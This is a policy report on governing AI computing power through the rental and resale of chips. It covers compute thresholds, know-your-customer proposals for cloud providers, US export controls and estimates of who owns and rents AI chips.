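# Attaching usage controls to the rental and resale of AI computing power

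## How AI computing power is sold, rented and measured

AI computing power, or compute, is the processing capacity that organisations use to train and run AI models. It comes mainly from specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which operators install by the thousand in data centres. Most organisations that train or run large models rent time on these chips over a network, by the hour or by the year, rather than owning them. Owners can also sell chips they no longer need. Governments and researchers now see rentals and resales as points at which to control who gets computing power and what they use it for. Their proposals and laws include identity checks on renters, monitoring of how chips are used, licences for access from abroad, and conditions that stay with a chip when it changes hands.

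Chips attract interest because they are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares compute with data and algorithms, the other technical inputs to an AI model. Anyone can copy a dataset or a program at almost no cost, whereas a chip's owner can deny a user access to it, and both can measure how much work it does. A handful of companies also dominate the design and manufacture of the leading chips. The paper also notes that some specialised models could do serious harm with little compute, and controls on large quantities of chips would miss them.

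### From the chip designer to the tenant

The H100, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia released in 2022, is still a common reference point for prices. Nvidia designs the chip, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes it under contract. Nvidia often sells the chips to server makers, which typically mount eight in one machine along with ordinary processors, memory and network links.

The first buyer of AI chips is often not the company that ends up operating them. Libnanews' *Nvidia*, a German-language account of the company's results for the quarter to October 2026, reports that three direct customers brought in about 36% of its revenue. Direct customers can be server builders or integrators, and one such intermediary may supply several operators. The location of a direct buyer's headquarters does not reliably show where the chips will run.

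The finished server goes into a data centre, a building with the power and cooling to run thousands of such machines. The company that runs the servers may own the building or lease space in it. In Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, the co-chief executive of IREN, a company that rents out GPUs, says a typical competitor leases someone else's data centre, while IREN secures the power, builds on its own land and installs the chips itself. When the building belongs to another company, that landlord knows who rents the floor space but may know nothing about who uses the machines.

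A compute provider is a firm that charges others to use the chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) places it between hardware makers and AI developers in the supply chain. It usually sells infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which is raw computing capacity on which customers run their own software. The customer, or tenant, may be a start-up that needs one chip for an afternoon or an AI laboratory that rents tens of thousands for years.

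Other firms can act as intermediaries between provider and tenant. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* describes Ornn, a start-up that routes capacity from providers and data centres to young companies that want short contracts. Tenants can also become sellers. In December 2026 World Journal's Chinese-language article *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* relayed brokers' accounts of AI developers that had rented too much compute and were reselling the excess, including a well-known start-up with monthly revenue in the tens of millions of dollars. The original provider has a contract with the first tenant and may never learn who the second one is.

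A rule can apply at the first sale of a chip, at a rental or at a resale. After the first sale the seller no longer has the chip, so any check has to come before delivery. In a rental the provider keeps the chip, and can monitor how the customer uses it and cut off access if something is wrong. Heim and colleagues therefore argue that controls on providers can be more precise than controls on chip exports. In a resale the owner sells the chip itself to someone else. theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, an interview with the head of a compute trading company, mentions one organised form, the sale of second-hand GPUs that the company and its partners have refurbished and certified. When a customer passes on rented hours, that is another rental, because the hardware stays with its owner.

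### Kinds of seller

The largest providers are the hyperscalers, general-purpose cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. They rent out GPUs alongside storage, databases and other services, and some design their own chips. Google offers customers a choice between its own processors and Nvidia's, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026).

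Specialist GPU clouds, known as neoclouds, do little besides rent out AI chips. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, treats them as a separate business with its own costs and margins. Neoclouds include large companies that supply leading AI laboratories and small ones that serve individual programmers.

A GPU marketplace matches owners of spare chips with renters, and often owns no hardware itself. A listed machine may belong to a neocloud, a university or an individual. This complicates any duty to check customers, because the marketplace holds the customer's account while someone else runs the machine.

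A company that buys GPUs and trains its own models on them is using private compute, which rental rules can't cover because there is no tenant. Heim and colleagues try to close this gap by counting a large owner as a provider even when its only customer is itself, so that a technology company could not escape the rules by labelling its use internal. That would require a law on owners, which is broader than a law on rentals. The reach of rental rules therefore depends on how much of the world's AI compute is private and how much each kind of provider holds.

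### Training, inference and what the provider can see

Developers use chips mainly for training and inference. In training, a model processes vast amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Inference is the running of a trained model, as when a chatbot answers a question. A large training run uses thousands of chips on one job for weeks or months. Inference consists of many small jobs, and an operator can run many copies of the same model at once. Sastry and colleagues describe training as the most compute-intensive part of development, but inference for a popular model can also use a great deal of compute.

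Customers who want only a model's answers do not need to rent chips. AI companies sell access to models that they run themselves, handling customers' questions directly and charging by the token, a small unit of text. Heim and colleagues do not count these services as compute provision, which they limit to sales that give customers enough freedom to run what they like.

How much a provider can observe depends on what it rents out. The usual product is a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that behaves like a separate machine but shares physical equipment with others. The provider controls the hypervisor, the program that allots processor time, memory and chips to each customer, so it can record how heavily a customer uses the equipment. It could often technically inspect memory or storage too, but contracts and privacy law restrict this, and some newer chips can encrypt a customer's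 data while processing it.

The alternative is to rent the whole physical machine, which the trade calls bare metal. The customer controls everything from the operating system upwards. The provider can still measure the machine's power draw, temperature and network traffic from outside, but it may not be able to get detailed readings from inside the chip unless the customer agrees to install monitoring software. Massed Compute's sales page, *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand*, lists both products. Hourly GPUs are ready in about 90 seconds, while a physical server for one customer takes one to three days, and the company advertises the server as the choice for extra privacy and security. Some virtual machines fall in between, because the provider gives the customer direct control of a physical GPU, an arrangement known as passthrough.

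Heim and colleagues judge that every provider has at least billing records and basic data on how its hardware is used. They think this information is probably enough to tell a large training run from inference and to estimate how much compute a customer has used. It would not show what data a model was trained on or whether the developer had tested it for dangerous abilities. With the methods available in 2024, checking either would have required access to the customer's code and data.

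### FLOP, chip-hours and TPP

The basic unit of computing work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. The size of a training run is measured by its total number of FLOP. (FLOPs is the plural, but FLOPS usually means operations per second.) Several US laws and proposals have set a compute threshold, an amount above which a duty applies, at 10^26 FLOP.

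Providers bill by the chip-hour, meaning one chip for one hour, rather than in FLOP. S&P Global Energy now publishes daily assessments of the price of a GPU-hour, much as it does for power and natural gas. Converting chip-hours to FLOP requires the chip's speed and its utilisation, the share of that speed that goes into useful work. Utilisation is well below 100% in a large cluster because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

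An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes:

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69.4 million chip-hours

That is about 32,000 H100s running continuously for 90 days. The estimate depends on the assumed utilisation. The run would need 93 million chip-hours at 30% utilisation and about 56 million at 50%.

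The run's cost depends on the rental price used. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 per chip-hour for completed neocloud rentals on 16 October 2026. At that price, the run would cost about $190 million. The median rate advertised that week by a separate sample of 34 providers was $3.53. Hyperscalers tend to charge more. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists prepaid capacity at Amazon Web Services at $5.97. Long commitments have usually been cheaper, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts one-year contracts at $2.35 in March 2026.

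| Price basis | Dollars per H100-hour | Cost of a 10^26 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, March 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | 2.35 | $163 million |
| Completed neocloud rentals, 16 October 2026 (EconoTimes) | 2.74 | $190 million |
| Median advertised rate, mid-October 2026 (EconoTimes) | 3.53 | $245 million |
| Prepaid block, Amazon Web Services, October 2026 (IntuitionLabs) | 5.97 | $415 million |

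These sums cover only the final run, not failed attempts, smaller experiments or staff. A developer also could not order 32,000 chips at the hourly rate, because providers normally negotiate contracts for blocks of that size. The prices also go out of date quickly. The price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows the average H100 rental falling from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. But Phillips (2026) found in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that GPU rental prices had risen over 2026 as a whole.

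Using newer chips changes the number of chip-hours a training run needs more than it changes the cost. Nvidia's B300 is a little over twice as fast as the H100 at the same precision, so at 40% utilisation the run would take about 31 million chip-hours. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* gives a B300 price of $7.19 an hour in late November 2026, which makes the total roughly $220 million. A legal threshold set in chip-hours would therefore need a separate figure for each model of chip, unlike one set in FLOP.

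US export rules use another measure, total processing performance (TPP), which rates the chip itself. TPP is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, at whichever precision gives the highest result. An H100 scores about 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800. Eight-bit operations run twice as fast on the same chip and give the same score, so a maker gains nothing by quoting the speed at lower precision.

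TPP adds up across chips, so a cluster of 1,000 H100s has about 15.8 million TPP. The 12 million TPP threshold in the US remote access rule of November 2026 corresponds to roughly 760 H100s. TPP measures capacity but not how long anyone uses it. The 1,000-chip cluster would need almost eight years to finish the 10^26 FLOP run, so a TPP threshold can cover a cluster far too small to complete such a run in a practical time.

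### US export controls in outline

An export control is a rule that requires a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain places or people. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, administers the controls on advanced chips. It writes the regulations, decides on licence applications with other departments, keeps a list of foreign organisations that face extra restrictions, and investigates violations. The controls can also apply to shipments between other countries, so a company in Malaysia that sends a controlled chip on to China may need a US licence. They also cover many chips that factories outside the United States make with American technology, including the H100, which is made in Taiwan.

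Whether a shipment needs a licence depends partly on its destination, and BIS sorts countries into groups to determine this. Country Group D:5 consists of the about twenty countries under a US arms embargo. China is the most important member for AI chips. Others include Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Myanmar, Afghanistan, Iraq, Libya, Somalia, Sudan and Zimbabwe, and the membership changes when the State Department revises its embargoes. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China, and its chip rules generally name Macau alongside the group. Ownership also matters under these rules, so a shipment to Singapore can need a licence if the buyer's parent company is headquartered in a D:5 country.

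All of this concerns the movement of hardware. A company in Shenzhen that rents H100s in a Singapore data centre never takes possession of a chip, and the provider that bought them may not have needed a licence or may have obtained one properly. By late 2026 such rentals were an established trade. According to The Business Times, the head of a compute exchange said providers in Singapore, Taiwan and elsewhere in the region had been counting on Chinese tenants and were looking for American ones after the US government tightened its rules in November.

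## Proposals to make compute providers check and report on their customers

Because US export controls covered sales of advanced chips but not rentals, several researchers proposed that compute providers identify their customers, track how much compute they use, and report some of them to the government. Most of these proposals date from 2023 and 2024. Later rules and bills adopted some parts and left out others.

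### Why compute, and why rentals

Sastry and colleagues base the case for governing compute on four properties. Compute is excludable because owners can deny access to their chips, and quantifiable because they can measure the work the chips do. It is detectable because large-scale training takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and in early 2024 Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs.

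Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties, well above any other input. Data and algorithms both rate low for detectability. Skilled staff rate low for quantifiability, because nobody has a good way to count talent. A finished model is also hard to detect, since one copy runs on fairly little hardware and anyone who steals the weights can pass them on. The paper concludes that governments can't rely only on regulating how people use finished models, and need some oversight of training. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and they suit large training runs better than small-scale inference.

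Export controls already apply when a chip is sold. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment sent to BIS in December 2023, Heim and Egan argue that renting out chips offers more control than exporting them. A government can decide which country a chip goes to first and punish a buyer who breaks the rules, but it cannot directly control who gets the chip next or what they do with it. A cloud provider can monitor use, recheck a customer's identity during the contract, and cut off access. A few exported chips matter little, but a country can pool many small purchases into a large cluster, whereas a rental customer keeps nothing once the contract ends.

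That last point holds for the hardware only. A customer whose access ends after a training run still has the model.

Heim and Egan used the comparison to argue against a general ban on renting to China. They thought a ban would lose US providers business and push Chinese developers towards domestic chips or less regulated countries. They preferred to restrict customers on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that face extra controls, and to widen the restrictions if new models proved dangerous. Restricting specific customers requires providers to know who their customers are.

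### Egan and Heim's scheme, step by step

Earlier that year, the same two researchers had set out a way to do this in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). They borrowed the idea from banking, where know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a bank to establish who its clients are and who owns them.

The scheme sets a compute threshold so that most customers never face the full checks. The provider converts the chip-hours on its bills into FLOP and compares the total with the threshold, which the government sets. Egan and Heim first suggested roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. In their comment to BIS, they accepted the higher figure of 10^26 FLOP from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. No existing model had used that much compute at the time, but they expected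 the next generation to reach it.

A provider will usually know about a large customer in advance, because nobody orders thousands of chips without talking to its sales staff. For customers who buy gradually, the provider tracks total chip-hours, with warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reaches the threshold without completing the checks loses access. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most developers use far less than the threshold and a handful use far more.

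The running total covers everything the customer rents, including experiments and failed attempts. Egan and Heim note that this can be two to four times the compute used in the final training run. A customer could therefore cross the threshold when its largest model had used only a quarter of the threshold amount.

The checks resemble those for opening a business bank account. The provider collects the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, and lists of directors and senior managers. For key staff and every beneficial owner, it also collects a full name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and the number of an official identity document. A beneficial owner here is anyone who holds at least 25% of the company or exercises substantial control over it. The provider checks the answers against government registries, asks in general terms what the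 compute is for, and looks into any firm the customer will sublet to.

Egan and Heim thought companies would have the ownership details ready, partly because a US rule due to take effect in January 2024 would require them to report their owners to the Treasury. The Treasury exempted US companies from that rule in March 2025, so providers would now have less information for checking domestic customers' answers.

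After the checks, the provider watches for changes, such as a much larger order or a pattern of use that doesn't fit the stated purpose. It also compares the customer with high-risk profiles written by the government and reports any match. Some possible criteria are simple to apply, such as whether the customer is on the Entity List or a sanctions list. Others need judgement, such as "significant ties" to a country of concern, unclear funding, or a request for far more compute than today's leading models need. The provider records each decision to grant or deny compute above the threshold so investigators can review it later.

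US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reports rose sharply. Egan and Heim therefore wanted substantial fines, possible rewards for whistleblowers, and a new unit in the Commerce Department with enough technical knowledge to question a cloud company.

### Four roles for a provider

In 2024 Heim and colleagues expanded the idea from identity checks to four roles for compute providers: securing, record keeping, verifying and enforcing. They based their account of what providers can see on published privacy policies and six interviews with large and small providers. These sources show what some companies collect, but not that every GPU cloud does so.

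Securing means protecting models and data from theft. Providers already guard their buildings, control who can reach the equipment, update its built-in software and run firewalls, while customers look after their own data and staff accounts. Heim and colleagues think these measures can stop opportunistic thieves but not state-backed hackers. The role mainly requires stricter security standards at sites that hold the most capable models, and little new information about customers.

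A provider already has most of what it needs for record keeping, including each customer's name, billing address, payment details and IP addresses, the hardware ordered, and the hours of use. A new law would mostly settle which records to keep, for how long, and who may see them. Some of these records are more reliable than others, because a customer can give a false name or disguise its location but can hardly alter the provider's own count of chip-hours.

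Verifying takes more work because the provider has to check what the customer says. To confirm a large customer's identity, the provider would need ownership documents and, in risky cases, a background report from investigators. The customer's bill gives an upper limit on how much compute they used. The provider can refine that estimate with readings of how busy the chips were, which some providers already collect.

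To classify workloads, or work out what kind of job a customer is running, providers can use power and network data that they often hold. They would also need customers to state their intended use, and labelled examples of known workloads to test their methods on. Heim and colleagues reject giving providers routine access to a customer's code or data. They hope that confidential computing, which uses chips that protect data during processing, will let customers prove particular facts about a job without revealing the rest. In 2024 nobody had fully validated those methods in commercial use.

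A provider can enforce a rule by suspending an account, as providers already do when customers break their terms. But it lacks information about who has permission to do what. Heim and colleagues suggest that a developer might have to prove that it had notified the government before it could start a large training run. Blocking one particular model is much harder, because the provider would have to recognise the model inside the customer's private workload.

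The paper keeps these roles separate from reporting. A provider could hold most records itself and hand them over only when a law required it or the provider had good reason to suspect a violation. This limits how much the government learns about ordinary customers, but it places a lot of trust in the provider. Some providers have invested in the AI companies they serve, and both profit if a model is finished quickly. Heim and colleagues propose outside inspections, whistleblower protection and perhaps licences for providers in such cases.

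### An example: a start-up that keeps growing

Suppose a new company rents H100s from one provider, and the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, or 69.4 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. The company rents 256 chips for 90 days, then 8,000 for 180 days, and then 16,000. The table combines Egan and Heim's scheme with the wider roles that Heim and colleagues describe.

| Stage | Share of threshold | Provider asks for | Provider records | Provider reports | Provider may refuse |
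|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 chips for 90 days | 0.8% at the end | Name and payment details | Chips ordered and hours used | Only regional totals that include this customer | Service under its ordinary terms, for example after fraud |
| 8,000 chips for 180 days | 50% on day 178 | Purpose of the order; ownership checks can begin | Contract, stated purpose and running total | That the customer is nearing the threshold, if providers share such information | Service under its ordinary terms |
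| 16,000 chips, first 53 days | 80% on day 54 | Directors, owners, source of funds and any subtenants | Identity documents and results of the checks | Any match with a high-risk profile | Further access if the customer won't explain its funding |
| 16,000 chips, next five weeks | 100% on day 90 | Any missing answers, and proof of notice to the government if the law requires it | The decision to grant or deny access | A large training run, if the law requires it | All further access if the checks are incomplete or the customer is on the Entity List |

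The provider would probably ask its main questions before signing the 8,000-chip contract. Heim and Egan noted in 2023 that orders for more than 512 chips usually involved negotiation. The warnings matter more for a customer who keeps adding small blocks of chips.

Suppose the ownership check shows that an investor who lives in China holds 30% of the start-up. The provider would report this if the government had listed such ties as a sign of risk. It could still serve the company, because Egan and Heim proposed barring only organisations on the Entity List from compute above the threshold. Heim and colleagues would also let the provider slow or limit the work during an investigation.

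A running total also needs a time limit. Without one, a company running a chatbot on a small cluster would eventually reach 10^26 FLOP without training anything.

### Is a FLOP threshold the right trigger?

A high threshold misses dangerous specialised models that need little compute. Egan and Heim would leave those models to other safeguards, because a threshold low enough to catch them would flood the government with reports on harmless customers. They argue that the FLOP total is an easy way to find the few developers at the frontier, where they expect serious new risks to appear first.

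The threshold also goes out of date. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But the largest developers keep using more compute, so a fixed threshold covers more of them each year. In 2023, Egan and Heim expected training requirements to keep doubling every six to twelve months. They proposed that government and industry review the threshold regularly.

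Prices have also fallen quickly. Heim and Egan estimated in December 2023 that a 10^26 FLOP run on rented H100s would cost at least $350 million, assuming $5 per chip-hour. At neocloud prices in October 2026, the same run costs about $190 million. A threshold that was meant to affect only the richest developers now reaches somewhat smaller ones.

Heim and colleagues would add other criteria, such as the type of training data, the design of the model, how widely a developer deploys it and how much it can do without supervision. These are closer to what makes a model dangerous, but a provider can't see most of them. The proposals still use FLOP totals partly because the provider can calculate them from a bill.

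Egan and Heim left inference out of their scheme, but a developer can get better results from an existing model by giving it more computing time per question. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers whether providers could watch for unusual amounts of inference, which someone searching for software flaws might use. It is uncertain whether such use would stand out from ordinary demand. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that checks designed for a few large training customers would have to handle huge numbers of inference requests, many of them generated by software. The paper also relays an argument that capable open-weight models, which anyone can download, make control through a few cloud providers partly obsolete.

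A FLOP threshold is more useful for choosing which customers to question than for deciding whom to refuse, because crossing it shows that a customer has used a lot of compute, not that the customer's model is dangerous.

### Costs, privacy and moving abroad

Banks spend heavily on these checks. Heim and Egan cite an estimate of $56.7 billion for financial-crime compliance in the United States and Canada in 2022. They argue that checks on compute customers would apply more narrowly, because banks have to check every customer, while a 10^26 threshold would affect only a few AI developers and the providers large enough to serve them. They also respond to the objection that providers already investigate anyone who spends this much, arguing that some companies do only what the law requires and that voluntary checks don't give the government consistent reports.

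The response to concerns about cost applies only to schemes with a high compute threshold. In January 2024, BIS proposed that US providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of all foreign customers, regardless of what they rent. Heim and colleagues report criticism that this broader requirement would do little to prevent cyberattacks and would harm privacy and the competitiveness of US providers. A small GPU cloud with hundreds of foreign customers would need staff and software to check them all, and would probably pay more per customer than Amazon. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that new rules could strengthen the largest companies, and suggest common standards and free tools for smaller ones.

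Heim and colleagues argue that privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) mainly protect individuals, whereas customers at this scale are companies. That is true of chip-hours and power readings but less convincing for the identity checks, which collect directors' home addresses and passport numbers. European courts have already struck down two arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States, and Heim and colleagues expect similar disputes if US providers must report on European customers. One solution they suggest is for the provider to report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based.

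Customers can also switch to foreign providers. Heim and Egan thought US providers' dominance, data-protection laws and the faster connections that nearby data centres offer would slow this at first. In the long run, they feared that developers would choose less regulated countries, and that US providers might transfer their overseas data centres to foreign owners. They wanted allied governments to adopt matching rules, perhaps through a body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering.

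Heim and colleagues doubt that governments would cooperate as readily as they did in banking. Most governments want to stop terrorist financing, but some may see loose rules on compute as a way to attract investment, much as Ireland attracted companies with low taxes. As a fallback, Heim and colleagues suggest allowing sales of advanced chips only to countries that supervise their compute providers. That would give governments a reason to join, but it would bring back the hardware controls that rental rules were meant to improve on. It would also work only while the United States and its partners make chips that others can't replace.

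*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further by proposing that governments or an international regulator impose the duties. Providers would link their usage logs to verified identities and deny unverified customers compute above the threshold. Inspectors would examine the records and the systems that produced them. Customers could then gain little by moving between participating countries, but the plan depends on countries with large data centres agreeing to take part.

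### What later proposals kept

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 came closest to putting the scheme into practice. It required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which US providers would report foreign customers who trained large models. BIS's January 2024 proposal combined this reporting with identity checks from President Trump's 2021 order on cyberattacks. The proposal left out American customers, whom Heim and colleagues wanted to include because domestic developers could also produce dangerous models. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the 2021 order remained a legal basis for the identity checks.

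Asad Ramzanali argued for keeping that part in *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025). He asks Congress to direct BIS to finish the rule without the duty to report on AI models. Civil-society groups had objected that the reporting duty didn't match proven risks and would be hard to administer. Other commenters had questioned whether the two orders gave BIS enough authority, and a law would settle that question. His version would identify far more customers than Egan and Heim's scheme but give the government much less information about who was training large models.

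Ramzanali returned to KYC in *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, an early 2026 essay in Issues in Science and Technology that proposes it as one of six measures for regulating the cloud. Most of the others aim to weaken Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which together take almost two-thirds of cloud revenue. He argues for KYC on the grounds that anonymous customers could use large amounts of compute for cyberattacks or unauthorised AI training. He says less about whether compliance costs would help the three big companies against smaller rivals.

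A visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, supported him that spring in *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*. The fellow's main concern is China. Providers still had no binding duty to verify their customers, and one Chinese university's use of banned chips through Amazon came to light only because Reuters journalists read procurement documents. The article links know-your-customer checks to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to rented chips, because a provider can't refuse a restricted customer it hasn't identified. The fellow rejects the objection that this amounts to surveillance, since the government would learn who the customers are but not what they do on the machines. That reply applies to identity checks, but not to broader schemes in which providers also classify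 workloads.

In 2023 Heim and Egan wanted providers to tell the Commerce Department every six months how much compute each region was renting. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a narrower form of usage report to check compliance with possible limits on restricted customers. Twice a year, providers would report the total FLOP used by each customer, with bills and usage records as evidence. The method of counting FLOP comes from Heim and colleagues. The paper predicts that providers would also have to share information with one another, because a customer could divide its work among several of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the same warning about customers whom a provider has turned away.

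The US remote access rule of November 2026 does not use FLOP totals, and sets its threshold in TPP instead.

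## How much AI computing power is rented, and from whom

The reach of rental rules depends on who owns the world's AI chips and what the owners do with them. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, which are each chip's peak speed at 8-bit precision divided by an H100's.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google had about 25%, or 5 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rented abroad.

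### How the ownership estimates work

Chip makers publish their revenue but rarely say how many chips each customer bought. In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI estimates total chip sales from revenue and average prices, then divides the chips among owners. For Nvidia, whose chips make up most of the total, it starts from the company's statements that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. It then uses financial analysts' estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024, Meta 11%, and Amazon and Google 8% each.

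The researchers compare these shares with what each company invests. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia chips would have been a shrinking part of Meta's total investment, which is hard to believe of a company building so many AI data centres. They raised the figure to about 13%. They also allow for the 5–10% discount that hyperscalers get. If hyperscalers make up half the market and pay 10% less, each dollar they spend buys this many times more chips than the average price implies:

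(1 − 0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.1) ≈ 1.06

The shares of individual companies are less certain than the combined figure. Nvidia's statements put a limit on estimates of its largest customers' combined purchases, but the estimated split between Amazon and Google in 2025 rests largely on older analyst reports. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the owners of about a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia chips, though neoclouds may hold most of it.

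The evidence is better for CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, because it is a listed company that publishes a lot about its capacity. In 2024 it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts of power, or 1,472 watts per GPU. For 2025 it published only its power capacity, so Epoch AI used that to estimate the number of chips, allowing for newer models that draw more power. It estimated that CoreWeave had about 520,000 GPUs at the end of 2025, equivalent to 852,000 H100s. As a check, Epoch AI calculated that the installed chips should have earned $4.93 billion in rent that year, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

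### What share is rented

Ownership figures don't show how much compute is for rent. Hyperscalers rent out some chips, give others to their own AI laboratories, and use the rest for products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes the relative size of these uses as quite unclear.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all their compute, and together they used about 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, of which about 16 million were running if installation takes three months. These two companies alone rented about 18% of the world's working AI compute, which gives a rough lower limit for the share that is rented.

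The rented share can be no larger than what remains after subtracting the computing power that owners clearly kept for themselves. Meta had 2.3 million H100-equivalents and no cloud business. xAI, now part of SpaceX, had about 550,000 in its own data centres. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, which leaves 2.5 million for other uses. Subtracting these amounts from the 20 million sold leaves 73%. The true share is probably well below that, because the half that goes to Google's cloud division includes the chips that run its Gemini models for business customers, and Microsoft and Amazon also use many of their own chips.

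Revenue gives a rough idea of how concentrated the sellers are. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, put the cloud market at $167.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with Amazon holding 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) lists Oracle and Alibaba at 4% each, SpaceX at 3% and CoreWeave at 2%. But AI services make up only about a third of this market, and companies that specialize in AI computing have a larger share of that third than of the whole.

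### Where the leading developers get their compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025, whoever owned it.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 (90% range) | Main source of compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | Owned by its parent company |
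| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | Owned by its parent company, with some rental |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million) | Mostly its own data centres |

Together they used about 6.1 million, or 38% of the compute then running. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 48% of the compute they used. A rule on rentals would therefore have covered about half of the compute used by the leading developers, and almost none of what Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI used.

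The estimates vary in quality. OpenAI published its total power capacity, 1.9 gigawatts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts it into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales mix. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gives nearly the same number, 1.64 million chips. The Anthropic figure depends on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, sent to its own investors. The memo put Anthropic's power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, although Anthropic's reported cloud spending was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference. The DeepMind figure assumes that the laboratory gets about half of Google's compute, and Epoch AI considers anything from a third to two-thirds plausible.

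Much of this rental happens through long-term contracts or at sites built for one customer, rather than by the hour. Amazon built a campus in Indiana for Anthropic and had installed about 700,000 of its own Trainium chips there by the end of 2025. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026) describes a confidential prospectus in which Anthropic committed to spend at least $111.1 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon, whether or not it uses the capacity. The contracts run for seven to ten years.

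Other deals are more flexible. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 GPUs, and part of its larger neighbour. The September prospectus described most of Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX as cancellable at 90 days' notice. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October, or about $11.50 per GPU-hour. Chips can therefore come under a rental rule when their owner rents them out, as SpaceX did with the previously private Colossus 1, and leave it when the rental ends.

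Anthropic is also moving towards an arrangement that is harder to classify, called Anthropic Direct, in which partners supply the building, the power and the day-to-day operation while Anthropic leases the computing capacity (UA.News, *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, 2026). Reuters puts Anthropic's equipment leases connected with the chip company Broadcom at about $161 billion. A firm that finances equipment may never see how the customer uses it, and the data-centre operator may have no contract for the chips. A law that defines a provider as whoever sells cloud services could miss both. To cover such leases, the law would need to name the party that must keep records.

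### When provider and developer depend on each other

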